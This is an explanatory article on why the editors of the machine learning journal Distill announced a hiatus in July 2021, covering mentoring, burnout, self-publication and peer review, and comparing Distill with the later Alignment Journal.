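# The July 2021 "Distill Hiatus" post and the reasons the editors gave

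## What Distill was and what its editors announced in July 2021

Distill was an online-only, peer-reviewed journal of machine learning research. It specialised in interactive articles, whose diagrams readers can manipulate to explore an idea. Its founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter of the research group Google Brain, formally launched it on 20 March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the non-profit research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. On 2 July 2021 its editors announced a hiatus, and its last articles came out two months later.

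Some accounts say Distill started in 2016 and others say 2017 because, as *Distill Update 2018* noted, it ran informally for several months before presenting itself as a journal. The issue list in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* begins with September 2016, half a year before the launch. The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing-industry blog, found this odd in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). The informal period also explains why the 2021 announcement refers to "five years" in one place and "four years" in another.

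The editors were volunteers with research jobs elsewhere. To submit an article, an author built it as a web page, stored it in a repository on GitHub (a site where programmers keep code and discuss changes to it) and emailed the editors. According to the submission guidelines, the initial decision on whether the article was a fit took one to four weeks, and peer review took roughly another one to three months. Reviewers left their comments in the repository's issue tracker. When the article was published, the repository and its reviews became public, and readers could then file objections. The guidelines also included a warning that a suitable article often takes more than 100 hours to make.

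The Distill template, an open-source web format that anyone may use, provided much of the technical groundwork for an article, but authors had to make their own diagrams. Distill's guide for authors explained that an article in its simplest form is a single HTML file with one extra line that loads the journal's styling and its handling of citations and footnotes.

### What the format added: the momentum article

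The editors' favourite example of the form was an article on momentum, a standard trick for speeding up the training of machine learning models. Training usually means adjusting a set of numbers $w$ to make an error measure $f(w)$ as small as possible. The basic method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

$$w^{k+1} = w^k - \alpha \nabla f(w^k)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step-size. Momentum gives the method a short memory. It keeps a running total $z$ of past slopes, which fades by a factor $\beta$ at each step, and moves along that total instead:

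$$z^{k+1} = \beta z^k + \nabla f(w^k), \qquad w^{k+1} = w^k - \alpha z^{k+1}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives plain gradient descent. People usually explain the difference with a picture of a heavy ball rolling down a hill. In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Goh (2017) accepted this picture but thought it left too much out, and worked through a bowl-shaped (quadratic) surface, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

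On such a surface the error splits into independent components, one for each of the bowl's natural directions. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a component with curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, and the same step-size $\alpha$ has to be used for every direction. In Goh's running example the curvatures are 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Any step-size above 2 makes the steepest component grow without limit, and even just below 2 the flattest one loses only about 2 per cent of its error per step.

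How bad this gets depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which mathematicians call the condition number, $\kappa$. With the best possible settings, the error shrinks per step by these factors:

$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1} \qquad\qquad \text{momentum: } \frac{\sqrt{\kappa} - 1}{\sqrt{\kappa} + 1}$$

In the running example $\kappa$ is 100, so the factors are about 0.98 for gradient descent and 0.82 for momentum. Gradient descent needs roughly 345 steps to cut the error a thousandfold, and momentum needs about 35.

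A PDF could include all of that, but not the interactive controls. The article opens with a plot of the path an optimiser takes across a surface, with sliders for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Readers can drag them to watch the path crawl, oscillate or speed up, and can then do the same in later diagrams that show the error components separately. This lets them see how the behaviour changes between the few settings that an author would have had room to print.

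In their 2018 update, Distill's editors also wrote that building the interactive diagrams had helped Goh find gaps in his own thinking, particularly about how momentum changes the relative speeds of the different components. This is the editors' own account of a single case, but it explains why they regarded such diagrams as part of the research rather than decoration.

Goh's acknowledgments credit Carter with completely redesigning many of the diagrams and Olah with commenting on everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations. An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript, and a reader later caught another mistake in an equation. The article links to the reviews. The journal's mentorship, which matters a good deal to what happened later, was unpaid help like Carter's and Olah's, often dozens of hours per article.

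### Research debt and the founding aim

Two days after the launch, the founders published an essay on the problem they wanted Distill to address. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares science to a mountain where each generation piles new stones at the top and hardly anyone builds paths up the side. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that hastily written code creates later. Research debt is, similarly, the burden that builds up when researchers publish discoveries without explaining them well or fully digesting them.

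They argue that when an author doesn't work to explain an idea clearly, every reader has to do that work instead. The author's effort is the same however many people read the result, but the readers' total effort grows with each reader. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours in total. As a field grows, understanding everyone else's work eventually takes too much effort, and researchers retreat into narrower specialities.

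Olah and Carter called the remedy distillation and held that it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They argued that plenty of people wanted to do this work but few did, because explanation "isn't seen as a real research contribution" and so the field offered them no career path. They set aside two other explanations, that researchers like their work to look difficult and that they dislike explaining. They based their argument on their own experience and had no survey to support it.

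In a 2017 farewell post on the blog colah, whose deep learning articles had drawn more than two million reads, Olah described a nagging sense that explaining other people's discoveries was somehow illegitimate. Olah wrote that another reason to found a journal was that the owner of a personal or company blog always gets most of the credit, so co-authors from several institutions need a neutral place to publish.

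*Distill* was founded on the reasoning that if explanations and interactive work did not count because no academic venue would publish them, a proper academic venue should make them count. Carter and Olah (2017) made nearly this argument in the launch announcement on Google's research blog, titled *Distill*. Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, listed the ways the journal fit into ordinary scholarly publishing in a launch post for Y Combinator, also titled *Distill*. These included a serial number (ISSN) and entries in Google Scholar, where authors would get credit for citations by other researchers. The editors refused articles that were substantially similar to work formally published elsewhere, partly so that nobody would mistake a Distill article for the blog post accompanying a real paper. In 2021 they called this reasoning their theory of impact.

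A set of tools and a prize accompanied the journal. On launch day, OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017) and DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017) each published a post titled *Distill* that endorsed the project and mentioned contributions to the prize. Distill stated on its prize page that the prize had an initial endowment of $125,000, that each award was expected to be $10,000, and that the prize was legally separate from the journal.

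### How large it was

In August 2018 the editors reported that Distill had published 12 papers and drawn more than a million unique readers and over 2.9 million views. The papers averaged 23 Google Scholar citations each, which the editors estimated would put Distill in the top 2 per cent of journals in a standard index. They called this comparison "somewhat unfair" because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish mostly influential papers. With only 12 papers, one or two heavily cited ones can also raise the average substantially.

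The readership figures need similar care, because a view may last only a few seconds. The same update includes one measure of deeper use, the number of people who opened the notebooks that came with several articles. These notebooks are pages of runnable code that reproduce a diagram and let the reader alter the experiment. Over 6,000 people had opened one, about 3 per cent of those articles' readers.

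Distill's output stayed low. The full list on its home page now has 30 articles, discussions and collections, plus two notices from the editors. Its pool of contributors was also small. The Scholarly Kitchen counted 26 author credits in June 2018, and 21 of them belonged to Google employees.

### The announcement of 2 July 2021

Distill (2021) published the second of those notices, *Distill Hiatus*, on 2 July 2021 under the byline "Editorial Team". According to a note at the end, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the text. The note does not mention Carter or Arvind Satyanarayan, who had joined as an editor in 2018. The byline presumably includes them, but the essay does not list the team's members.

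The term was one year, starting that day, with the proviso that it "may be extended indefinitely". Several things were to carry on:

- Papers already under review kept their place.
- Published threads could keep growing. A thread was a collection of short articles and comments on one subject, such as *Circuits*, an attempt to reverse-engineer a single neural network.
- The editors might still publish commentary articles "in limited cases".
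- The template stayed available. Authors could use it for self-publication, which means putting a finished paper online themselves without a journal's decision, or could submit to venues such as VISxAI, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI.

The editors had also considered handing the journal to other people, but decided against it because they felt protective of its quirks and preferred to preserve it as it was.

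On 2 September 2021, after the announcement, the journal published two companion articles about graph neural networks, which are models for data such as molecules and social networks. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) and *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021) were presumably both in review when the hiatus began. The journal's issue list ends with September 2021.

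The July 2021 post announced a one-year pause and left open what would follow. People often say that it announced Distill's indefinite closure, but the site called the hiatus indefinite only later, on other pages. The overview page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now describes Distill as a journal "which operated 2016-2021" and is on an indefinite hiatus. The submission guidelines use the same phrase and state that the journal no longer accepts submissions, although the old instructions remain below.

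That was the situation in November 2026, more than four years after the original hiatus was due to end. The change of wording is undated and the home page has no later notice from the editors, so they seem to have extended the hiatus by editing these pages rather than making a second announcement. The home page still has the original one-line summary of the 2021 post, that Distill "will be taking a break". "Indefinite hiatus" is therefore the accurate description of the journal's present state, although the past tense on the overview page comes close to describing it as closed.

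In the 2021 post the editors gave these reasons for stopping:

- They no longer believed that publication in a journal like Distill changes how seriously most institutions take unconventional work.
- They had come to think that authors mainly lack time and a rare mix of scientific and design skills, and that a venue supplies neither.
- An editor who mentors an author must also accept or reject that author's paper.
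- Articles by the editors themselves, which they considered valuable, looked like self-promotion when their own journal published them.
- Self-publication seemed better for most papers, and a one-off website can give co-authors neutral ground.
- Reviews had become slow, and a half-hearted Distill might discourage other people from starting something better.
- Several of the volunteers had burned out.

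## How mentoring, high standards and conflicting roles led to burnout

Distill's editors put more effort into mentoring than into anything else, and mentoring was hard to combine with a journal's other work. They knew from the start that most researchers lacked the design skills a Distill article required, so they planned to help authors with the design themselves.

In the early years, an author who understood some piece of machine learning well, but had perhaps never made an interactive diagram, would typically send in a finished or nearly finished draft. An editor who saw promise in it would spend tens of unpaid hours redesigning diagrams, improving the prose and helping the author rethink the explanation. The same editor then had to accept or reject the article.

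### Why the help came late and often went to the wrong people

In the 2021 post, Distill's editors wrote that a mentor should ideally join a project early, share the author's interests and take on only as many people as they can mentor well. A journal can't arrange any of this, because anyone can send in a finished draft and the editors have to respond. They found it overwhelming to mentor everyone who submitted.

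The editors also found that their advice often came too late, because the author had already settled on the article's basic approach. If an author has built six working diagrams around a misleading analogy, an editor can make the diagrams clearer, but the most useful advice is to drop the analogy and discard most of the diagrams. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about writing an article for Distill, Greydanus (2020) described deleting everything and starting again a couple of times while drafting, but few authors would want to do that after submitting.

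Many authors also underestimated the work. The 100-hour warning in the guidelines was public by June 2018, when The Scholarly Kitchen quoted it, but the editors still listed underestimating the work as a problem three years later.

The editors wrote that being both mentor and judge was hard on the mentor and the mentee. They didn't elaborate, but an editor who has spent 50 hours on a draft wants it to succeed and knows how much work a rejection would waste. The author is getting advice from the person who will decide on the paper, so ignoring a suggestion or admitting to being stuck is risky.

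### How many hours it took

The available figures are rough estimates from different dates:

- In March 2017 Olah wrote on the blog colah that most of its deep learning articles had taken 50 to 200 hours each.
- By June 2018 Distill's guidelines gave the figure of 100 or more hours for an author's own work on an article.
- In August 2018 Distill's editors wrote that their mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article.
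- In July 2021 Distill's editors wrote that they had spent more than 50 hours on some of the early articles. They had generally cut this down since, but each article still took significant work.

The two figures for mentoring are consistent. At the top of the 2018 range, an editor spent nearly as much time as authors should themselves expect to spend, according to the guidelines. The editors compared the effort to writing a short article of their own, except that nobody else could see the work.

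If each of the 12 papers published by August 2018 had taken 20 to 80 hours of mentoring, the total would be:

$$12 \times 20 = 240 \text{ hours} \qquad \text{to} \qquad 12 \times 80 = 960 \text{ hours}$$

That is 6 to 24 full-time weeks if every paper took this much help. The total is only an illustration, since some papers probably didn't, especially those the editors wrote themselves. It also leaves out any submissions the editors worked on and then rejected, and the time they spent managing reviews, maintaining the template and judging the prize.

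About 100 weeks passed between the first issue and the 2018 update. Even the higher total, split evenly between the two founders, comes to only about five hours a week each over that time. That's a real burden on top of a research job, but plenty of volunteers manage it. So mentoring the published papers probably can't explain the overload by itself, unless the work came in bursts. It may have, since The Scholarly Kitchen counted four articles in the last three months of 2016 and only five in all of 2017.

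The editors' standards also made it hard to know when to stop. Olah had felt obliged to match the quality of earlier blog posts, so he couldn't publish even a passing thought without putting in a huge amount of energy. He moved to Distill partly to relieve that pressure. But the journal held other people's articles to an equally high standard, and the editors felt responsible for getting those articles to meet it. On a worksheet, Distill asked reviewers to score an article's structure and writing style from one to five, alongside the significance of its contribution. Distill warned in its guidelines that it would have to reject good articles that other venues might publish.

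### What the editors changed in 2018

Distill's editors had described most of these problems in their August 2018 update, three years before the hiatus. They called themselves "severely over-capacity" and wrote of "paralyzing dual roles" in which they had to both mentor authors and judge their work. They admitted that some authors' reviews had been slow and indecisive as a result.

The editors ended the mentorship policy. Distill now considered only complete articles and evaluated them as they stood, although articles already submitted stayed under the old policy by default. Instead of spending tens of hours on each author, the editors planned to look for forms of support that could reach more people. They also hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics.

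Next, the editors set up a procedure for acting editors, the outside researchers who decide on a paper when Distill's own editors have a conflict of interest. Previously, they had gone through the journal's steering committee whenever they needed an independent decision, so often that they felt they were pestering its members. Now they could choose someone from the relevant research community who was independent of the authors. The review log would name that person, and readers could see the name if Distill published the article.

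Finally, they wanted more editors. In the update, they introduced Satyanarayan and described growing the team as one of the most important factors in the journal's long-term success. They were also open to covering other disciplines, with two editors for each new topic so that neither would have to handle difficult cases alone. But they wanted only people who were "deeply aligned" with Distill's unusual values, and they had already noted that there were few potential editors.

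The editors wrote in 2021 that these changes hadn't been enough. They mentored less, but reviews had become much slower and more like those of a typical journal. Greydanus's blog post from January 2020 is consistent with this account. Olah and other editors had spent a lot of time teaching Greydanus the necessary skills and ways of thinking, and Greydanus advised future authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. The article may have been submitted before the policy changed, so this doesn't prove that the new rules failed. Greydanus also recommended the experience and later helped to draft the hiatus post.

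The new policy of asking for complete articles protected the editors from open-ended projects, but it also meant that any help they still gave was likely to come after an article was complete, which they later wrote was often too late.

### The unawarded prize

The Distill Prize had the same mismatch between standards and capacity, even though the judges didn't have to mentor anyone. On its prize page, Distill promised annual awards from 2018 and aimed to make decisions by the end of each February. In August 2018 the editors reported that they had received 59 submissions and had not yet awarded the prize. Several submissions were lecture series with many hours of material, and the editors had no good process for evaluating them. They blamed part of the delay on their own perfectionism and set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018. The prize page lists no winner.

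The endowment could have paid for 12 prizes, so money wasn't the obstacle. According to Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, a page about a March 2017 grant, the foundation also contributed $25,000 and agreed to administer the prize. It estimated a 60 per cent chance that someone would have administered the prize equally well without its funding, and only a 10 per cent chance that the prize would not have gone ahead. But a foundation's staff could hardly take over the judging, which required people who understood the research and had strong views about how to explain it. Distill's editors were already short of time for that kind of work.

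### Editors as authors

Mentoring also made it harder to separate editing an article from writing it. Some authors offered co-authorship to editors who had contributed a great deal, especially those involved early on. Distill's editors wrote in the 2021 post that this would have been healthy in many ways, because it would have rewarded editors for otherwise invisible work. But an editor can't independently judge a paper they co-authored. A different editor could make the decision, but the paper would still add to the number of articles by Distill's own editors, and Distill already had a reputation for publishing too many of those.

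Kent Anderson, the founder of The Scholarly Kitchen, had made this criticism on the blog in June 2018. Anderson wrote that 12 of Distill's 26 authors had been editors, but reached 12 by adding up articles: six co-authored by Olah, five by Carter and one by Satyanarayan. These were three people, so Anderson's claim that nearly half of the authors were editors is misleading, although the three did have a large share of the author credits. Satyanarayan had become an editor two months after publishing in the journal.

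Anderson also noted that Google owned the journal's web domain and that all three editors worked at Google Brain. Anderson thought this made it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", and that a journal that wanted to be taken seriously should separate itself from the company. Anderson had emailed questions to the editors and an advisory board member but received no reply.

The education technology writer Stephen Downes responded that researchers already took Distill seriously and that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. His response may explain the tone of Anderson's piece, but it doesn't answer the point about conflicts of interest. A better answer is that the editors were already using the steering committee to find independent decision-makers, as they reported two months later. Anderson didn't mention this and may not have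 known about it.

In 2021 the editors defended their own articles as one of the good things about Distill. Few people had both the interest and the skills to write in this form, so it was natural that many of them also helped run the journal. The editors invited some people to join them after those people had written an article, so recruiting, which was supposed to reduce conflicts of interest, could also add to the list of articles by editors. They pointed to the immense effort behind each of these articles and suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing.

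*Activation Atlas*, which Distill published after the 2018 update, supports the editors' case. Carter and Olah wrote it with three other researchers, and it lets readers explore what an image-recognition network has learned to represent. Greydanus recommended it as a good example of how to write a Distill article. But the popularity of the editors' articles, which shows that they were good, only partly answers Anderson's complaint about who decided to publish them. The relevant safeguard was the acting-editor procedure, and the editors conceded that even decisions made at arm's length could look dubious from outside.

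The editors avoided publishing several of their own articles that they thought readers would value, because doing so could look corrupt. They listed four ways in which Distill had done good: mentorship, excellent articles by people involved in the journal, its template, and encouragement and community for authors. The journal's structure was getting in the way of the first two. The editors concluded that if a structure makes a public good look corrupt, the structure may be at fault.

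### Burnout: structure or workload

In the 2021 post, the editors named conflicting goals as one of the biggest risk factors for burnout. They wanted to support authors but also had to reject them, and they wanted to write for Distill but also to keep it independent. They had also set themselves goals they couldn't reach, so they constantly felt they were falling short. And they had trouble deciding how much they owed to the authors who submitted, so it was never clear when an editor had done enough.

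Because several volunteers had burned out, the editors thought that problems with Distill's structure were partly responsible. Several cases do suggest a shared cause, whereas a single case might be due to personal circumstances. But these volunteers also had too much unpaid work on top of a job. That alone could burn out several people even if their roles didn't conflict, so the number of cases doesn't show which explanation is right.

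Other evidence gives the editors' explanation a little support. They complained about their dual roles as early as 2018, so they didn't invent the explanation to justify stopping. Burnout was also still a problem in 2021, after they had cut down on mentoring, which weakly suggests that hours weren't the only cause. But they didn't report how many hours they worked after 2018, how many submissions they received or how many volunteers burned out. Their total workload may have stayed the same or even grown. In the retrospective *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) also attributes the closure largely to burnout, but puts more weight on the labour itself, as each article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist.

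The two explanations also overlap, because the structure created extra work. An editor who champions an author will find it hard to reject the article and may spend another ten hours on it instead. An open call for submissions keeps bringing in new authors who need help. Paid staff could have shared these hours, but they would still have had to judge the authors they mentored. A mentoring scheme with no power to accept or reject articles could also have exhausted its volunteers if it took on too many people. Most likely, overload caused much of the burnout and the conflicting roles made it hard to cut back. This is consistent with the editors' account, since they claimed only that the structure was part of the cause.

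### Why they didn't carry on with less, or hand it over

The obvious alternative was to lower the standard and keep going, which was already happening by 2021. The editors had imagined a fast, responsive review with a lot of help for authors, and they were no longer sure that the review they actually offered was worth the authors' time.

The editors worried that a "half-hearted" Distill could harm people besides its own authors. Someone who could run a better journal of this kind might hold off because Distill already existed. People also cited Distill in discussions of publishing as an example of what a journal could be, although its editors no longer believed in the model. Anyone who copied it without knowing how much unpaid work it took might set themselves the same unachievable goals. The editors felt they should at least be open about how hard it had been, since even a passionate team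 publishing relatively few articles couldn't sustain it.

The first of these worries is the hardest to assess, because the editors gave no example of a project that Distill had discouraged. It also seems to be a reason to give the journal to someone else, since the editors wanted to put their energy into new projects. They rejected that option because they thought much of Distill's value lay in illustrating one "weird and idiosyncratic vision" of scientific publishing, which new owners might have diluted. They had been similarly selective in 2018, when they wanted many more people to help but only those who shared their values.

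There is a tension in the editors' argument, because a paused Distill might put people off starting a successor in the same way as a half-hearted one. A journal on hiatus keeps its name and reputation, and anyone thinking of starting a successor in July 2021 had to consider that Distill might reopen a year later. The editors invited others to build on the template, but they didn't discuss this risk.

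## Why the editors came to favour self-publication over a journal

By July 2021, Distill's editors thought that most papers would do better without a journal, and that Distill's own successes had little to do with being one. Their objection went beyond the amount of work a journal required of volunteers.

### The theory of impact and why they dropped it

Distill's founders believed that a journal would give explanatory work status, which would earn its authors academic credit (the recognition that counts towards jobs and promotions) and so lead to more of this work. In the hiatus post, the editors described the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. Authors could make something unusual that a university could treat as a paper.

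The editors gave two reasons for abandoning this theory. One was that the journal didn't seem to earn authors much extra credit. More liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and more conservative ones were unmoved even when a peer-reviewed journal had published it. The journal therefore made a difference only at institutions in between, which would count an article in Distill but ignore the same article on a blog. Olah said in August 2021 that he thought this group was pretty small.

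The other reason was that the editors now saw the difficulty of the work, rather than the lack of a venue, as the main obstacle for authors. They thought few people made such articles because doing so takes a lot of effort and needs both scientific and design skill, which few people combine. As a rough illustration, Olah said a tutorial might take five times as much effort as a typical paper, so even if an institution valued the two equally, anyone who wanted credit would write papers. Olah thought the people who did make these articles had a strong personal drive to do so.

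The effort problem is a stronger objection to the theory than institutions' failure to respect Distill, which a more prestigious journal might have overcome. If Olah's comparison is right, a journal would have to make one article worth about five ordinary papers, and it's hard to imagine any journal for explanations doing that.

The editors based both claims on their experience and offered no data. They didn't survey hiring committees, follow their authors' careers or publish figures on submissions. Their four years of working closely with authors still count as some evidence, especially about effort, where their experience is consistent with the journal's 100-hour warning and the hours they spent on mentoring.

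The editors' experience is a weaker guide to how institutions behave. Most of Distill's early author credits belonged to Google employees, who presumably needed academic credit less than someone applying for a university post. The editors therefore had few chances to see whether a Distill article helped with such an application. They also mostly met people who had already decided to write for Distill. Anyone who gave up on the idea because it wouldn't help their career would never have contacted them, so the editors would have heard more about the effort of writing an article than about the lack of academic credit for it. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a journal may never have offered much status in the field.

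### What they thought had worked

The editors still believed that Distill had done a lot of good. They attributed this to mentorship, the template, articles by people involved in the journal, and encouragement. None of these requires anyone to accept or reject a paper. Many authors who never published in Distill have used the template, for example. The editors therefore thought they could drop the journal and keep most of the value.

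The list may be incomplete, because in August 2021 Olah also credited Distill with giving the editors some credibility to run experiments in how science is done. In one experiment, other researchers wrote short papers about a disputed paper instead of reviewing it in the usual way, and Distill published them together with a summary. Some contributors spent months on what were effectively reviews, and the editors might have found it harder to recruit them for a blog post. If so, the journal's status helped the experiment, which the editors later relied on when they argued against ordinary peer review.

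### The case for self-publication

The editors' model for self-publication was arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. Posting there has become the dominant way to publish in many areas of physics, and much machine learning research appears there too. Because arXiv supports only PDFs, the editors imagined that interactive articles would appear on one-off websites or a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv".

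The editors listed some straightforward advantages of self-publication. It can be very fast, papers don't have to fit an existing journal's scope, and authors can choose any format. The editors also made a more interesting argument about incentives. Many authors ask colleagues for comments before submitting or posting a paper, and the editors thought this informal review was often smoother and faster than a journal's and produced more useful feedback.

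Distill's editors attributed the difference between journal review and review organised by authors to who controls the process. In a journal, the authors have the most at stake but can do little except wait. The journal's editors and reviewers don't share their hurry, and the reviewers often have far too many papers to read. When authors organise the review themselves, they are in charge and have the strongest reason to move quickly. Their reviewers are trying to help someone they know, and don't have to decide whether the paper deserves to be published.

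In 2017, one of Olah's reasons for founding a journal was to give co-authors neutral ground, but by 2021 the editors thought a standalone website was a simpler way to do this. Their example was the article *World Models*, which the researcher David Ha and collaborators built with the Distill template and published through GitHub Pages, GitHub's web hosting service. The article has its own site, so it doesn't look like the property of one author or institution.

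This shows that a capable team can manage without a journal, but it's only one example, and the team already had the skills that the editors considered rare. A less experienced author would still have to find the time and learn the design skills. By the editors' reasoning, self-publication shouldn't lead to many more interactive articles than Distill did. It does let authors publish the same articles without the overhead of a journal, and it frees people like the editors for other work.

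Self-publication also has drawbacks that the editors didn't discuss. Distill gave its authors a public record of the reviews and an entry in Google Scholar, and it has kept their articles online during the hiatus. The owners of a one-off site have to arrange these things themselves and keep the site running years after they've moved on to other projects.

### Their view of peer review

The editors didn't claim that peer review was useless. They granted that journals can provide five benefits through it, and they had doubts about some of them:

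- Review can protect against misinformation and results that nobody can reproduce. The editors replied that for every paper where the public has a strong interest in accuracy, such as one about COVID, there are thousands whose only audience is a handful of researchers, the same people whom journals ask to review. They also thought it unclear how well reviewers catch errors.
- Junior researchers can get feedback that they might not get elsewhere. The editors suspected that journals weren't a very effective way of providing it.
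- Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, may make publishing fairer. The editors suspected that there were better ways to promote equity too.
- Reviewers can save everyone else time by filtering out papers that aren't worth engaging with.
- Research groups at different institutions may have to respond to each other's criticism.

The editors gave no specific reply about filtering or criticism between groups. They asked whether journals were the best way to get all these benefits, and whether the benefits justified the enormous burden on editors, reviewers, authors and readers.

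Distill's own record on catching errors is mixed. A reviewer of Goh's momentum article caught some mistakes, but a reader later found another. Olah has also pointed to an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two groups of reviewers judged the same papers. A paper that one group accepted had only about a 50 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. That is better than random selection, because the conference accepts well under half of its submissions, but the decisions were still very noisy. However, the experiment measured whether reviewers agree on which papers to accept, and they could disagree about that and still be good at finding mistakes.

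The editors proposed concentrating review on papers that are important or controversial. They cited the discussion format as evidence, reporting that reviewers would put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when they felt a review mattered to the community and that others would see it as a scientific contribution.

This is plausible, but somebody still has to decide which papers are important before anyone has reviewed them. They will probably choose papers that are already getting attention, which is easier for a well-known group to get. Reviewers also can't spend months on many papers. The discussion experiment shows what they'll do for a paper people are already arguing about, which doesn't help an author whose paper nobody has noticed.

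The editors allowed for "a few exceptions" where centralised, journal-like bodies should keep an important role, but they didn't list them. Their COVID example suggests they meant papers where a mistake could harm the public. They also thought new forms of review, separate from any publisher, might develop alongside self-publication.

### Authors without connections

Informal review works well for authors with knowledgeable colleagues who'll read a draft, but a student at a university with no machine learning group may not know anyone to ask. The editors acknowledged that some junior researchers have no other source of feedback. They wanted to help them in more effective ways but didn't say how.

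AI safety research gives some idea of what can happen when researchers publish their own work online, because much of the field already does. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article based on interviews with researchers, many people in the field post on arXiv or on LessWrong, a community forum. The discussions there can be quick, detailed and constructive. But to join the more selective Alignment Forum, a writer must first earn the trust of existing members, and working on the subject professionally isn't enough. One researcher recruiting for a team admitted that it was much easier to deal with people he knew than to vet a stranger. He was talking about hiring, but a busy researcher choosing whose draft to read has the same reason to prefer acquaintances.

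Transformer also reported a complaint from some academics who study language processing. They said newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks that includes Distill's *Circuits* thread, don't engage with mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. But the article also described serious faults in conventional review. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, some reviewers pass the work to ChatGPT, and even the fastest conferences take around three months. Returning to ordinary review would bring back the problems that drove people to self-publish.

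The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values, had similar complaints but reached a different conclusion from Distill's editors. When they announced the journal, they argued that preprint servers and online forums are faster than journals but that trends and hype can steer reviewers' attention to the wrong papers. In a later post on the journal's planned features, they called feedback on informally published work "extremely uneven" and wrote that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review.

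This is a direct problem for the Distill editors' proposal, since online forums already do roughly that by concentrating on prominent papers. The Alignment Journal's founders had no measurements either, and they were making the case for their own journal. But both groups think the underlying cause is that reviewers have little reason to do the work well. Distill's editors wanted to motivate reviewers with papers that matter and with recognition for their reviews. The founders also want to give recognition, but they plan to pay reviewers as well.

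Under one schedule they suggested, a reviewer would get \$100 plus \$20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. There would be another \$100 for each week before a four-week deadline, and \$300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. For an excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, the payment in dollars would be:

$$2 \times (100 + 20 \times 20) + 2 \times 100 + 300 = 1500$$

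A reviewer would earn \$600 for an ordinary review of the same paper submitted a week early. After accepting a paper, the journal would publish the reviewers' names by default, and the reviewers could choose to sign the summary.

The founders thought spending an average of about \$3,000 per paper on review was reasonable. At that rate, \$125,000, the size of the Distill Prize's endowment, would cover about 41 papers, over three times as many as Distill had published by August 2018. So a small journal may be able to afford to pay reviewers.

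It isn't clear whether the scheme works. The founders had tried a cheaper version, at about \$850 per paper, for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower with later replies, and the founders couldn't separate the effect of payment from that of the conference deadlines. They hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

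The most useful part of the Alignment Journal's plan for authors without connections may be how it matches papers to reviewers. The journal lists submissions publicly and any researcher can volunteer to review one, so an author doesn't need to know a suitable reviewer. Under the journal's rules, every submission must normally be on a preprint server already, so authors keep the speed of self-publication and get the review afterwards. This is fairly close to the separate review that Distill's editors imagined, although the journal still decides whether to accept the paper.

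Two journals are trying to repair journal review, but neither has yet shown that authors or readers are better off. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October 2026 that submissions were open to everyone. The journal's home page that day showed four papers under review, two with no reviewers and two with fewer than they needed. A week later the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which had reviewed its papers in one yearly batch for a conference, also moved to accepting submissions all year round. Its editors hoped this would let them choose reviewers for their expertise instead of their availability.

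The Alignment Journal isn't a replacement for Distill. Its founders knew about the hiatus post, and in their notes on formatting they wrote that the "Distill post-mortem is well taken" and promised to discuss its lessons later. They don't plan to support interactive content, because they think the benefit is too modest for the effort. They will consider work that explains or combines existing ideas, as Distill did, but they reject interpretability papers that only report what researchers found inside a model. That rule would probably exclude some of Distill's best-known articles. They also intend to pay reviewers but not editors, although Distill's editors were the ones who burned out.

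## How researchers and commentators responded

Few public reactions to the hiatus survive from July 2021, so it's impossible to tell whether researchers generally accepted the editors' reasons. Most people who responded, then or later, admired Distill but disagreed about what had gone wrong, and so about what might have saved it.

Comet, a machine learning software company, covered the post within about a week in *Issue 8* of its newsletter. Comet mostly summarised the post, and was accurate on burnout, slow reviews and self-publication. But the headline was about an "indefinite hiatus", an early example of a common misreading, while the text below it correctly gave the term as a year that might be extended.

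Comet left out the editors' difficulty with publishing their own articles. It also listed neutral ground among the goals that conflicted with running a journal, although the editors had written only that a one-off website could provide it more simply. Comet added only that Distill had inspired a wave of tools for communicating machine learning, including Comet's own Reports product. It gave no evidence for this claim and had an interest in promoting the product.

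The open-data campaigner Pollock (2025) called Distill "amazing" and connected it with Pollock's old question of why people still create PDFs in the age of the web. Like Comet, Pollock didn't dispute the editors' explanation, though others did.

### Paying for the work

The most detailed disagreement came in an online discussion about how to interest senior academics in AI safety. Someone suggested founding a journal for the field, since academics need publications, but warned that journals are hard work and linked to the hiatus post as a post-mortem. The suggestion relied on much the same theory of impact that Distill's editors had abandoned in that post. That theory may suit AI safety better, because an ordinary technical paper takes far less effort than an interactive article, so academic credit could make more difference.

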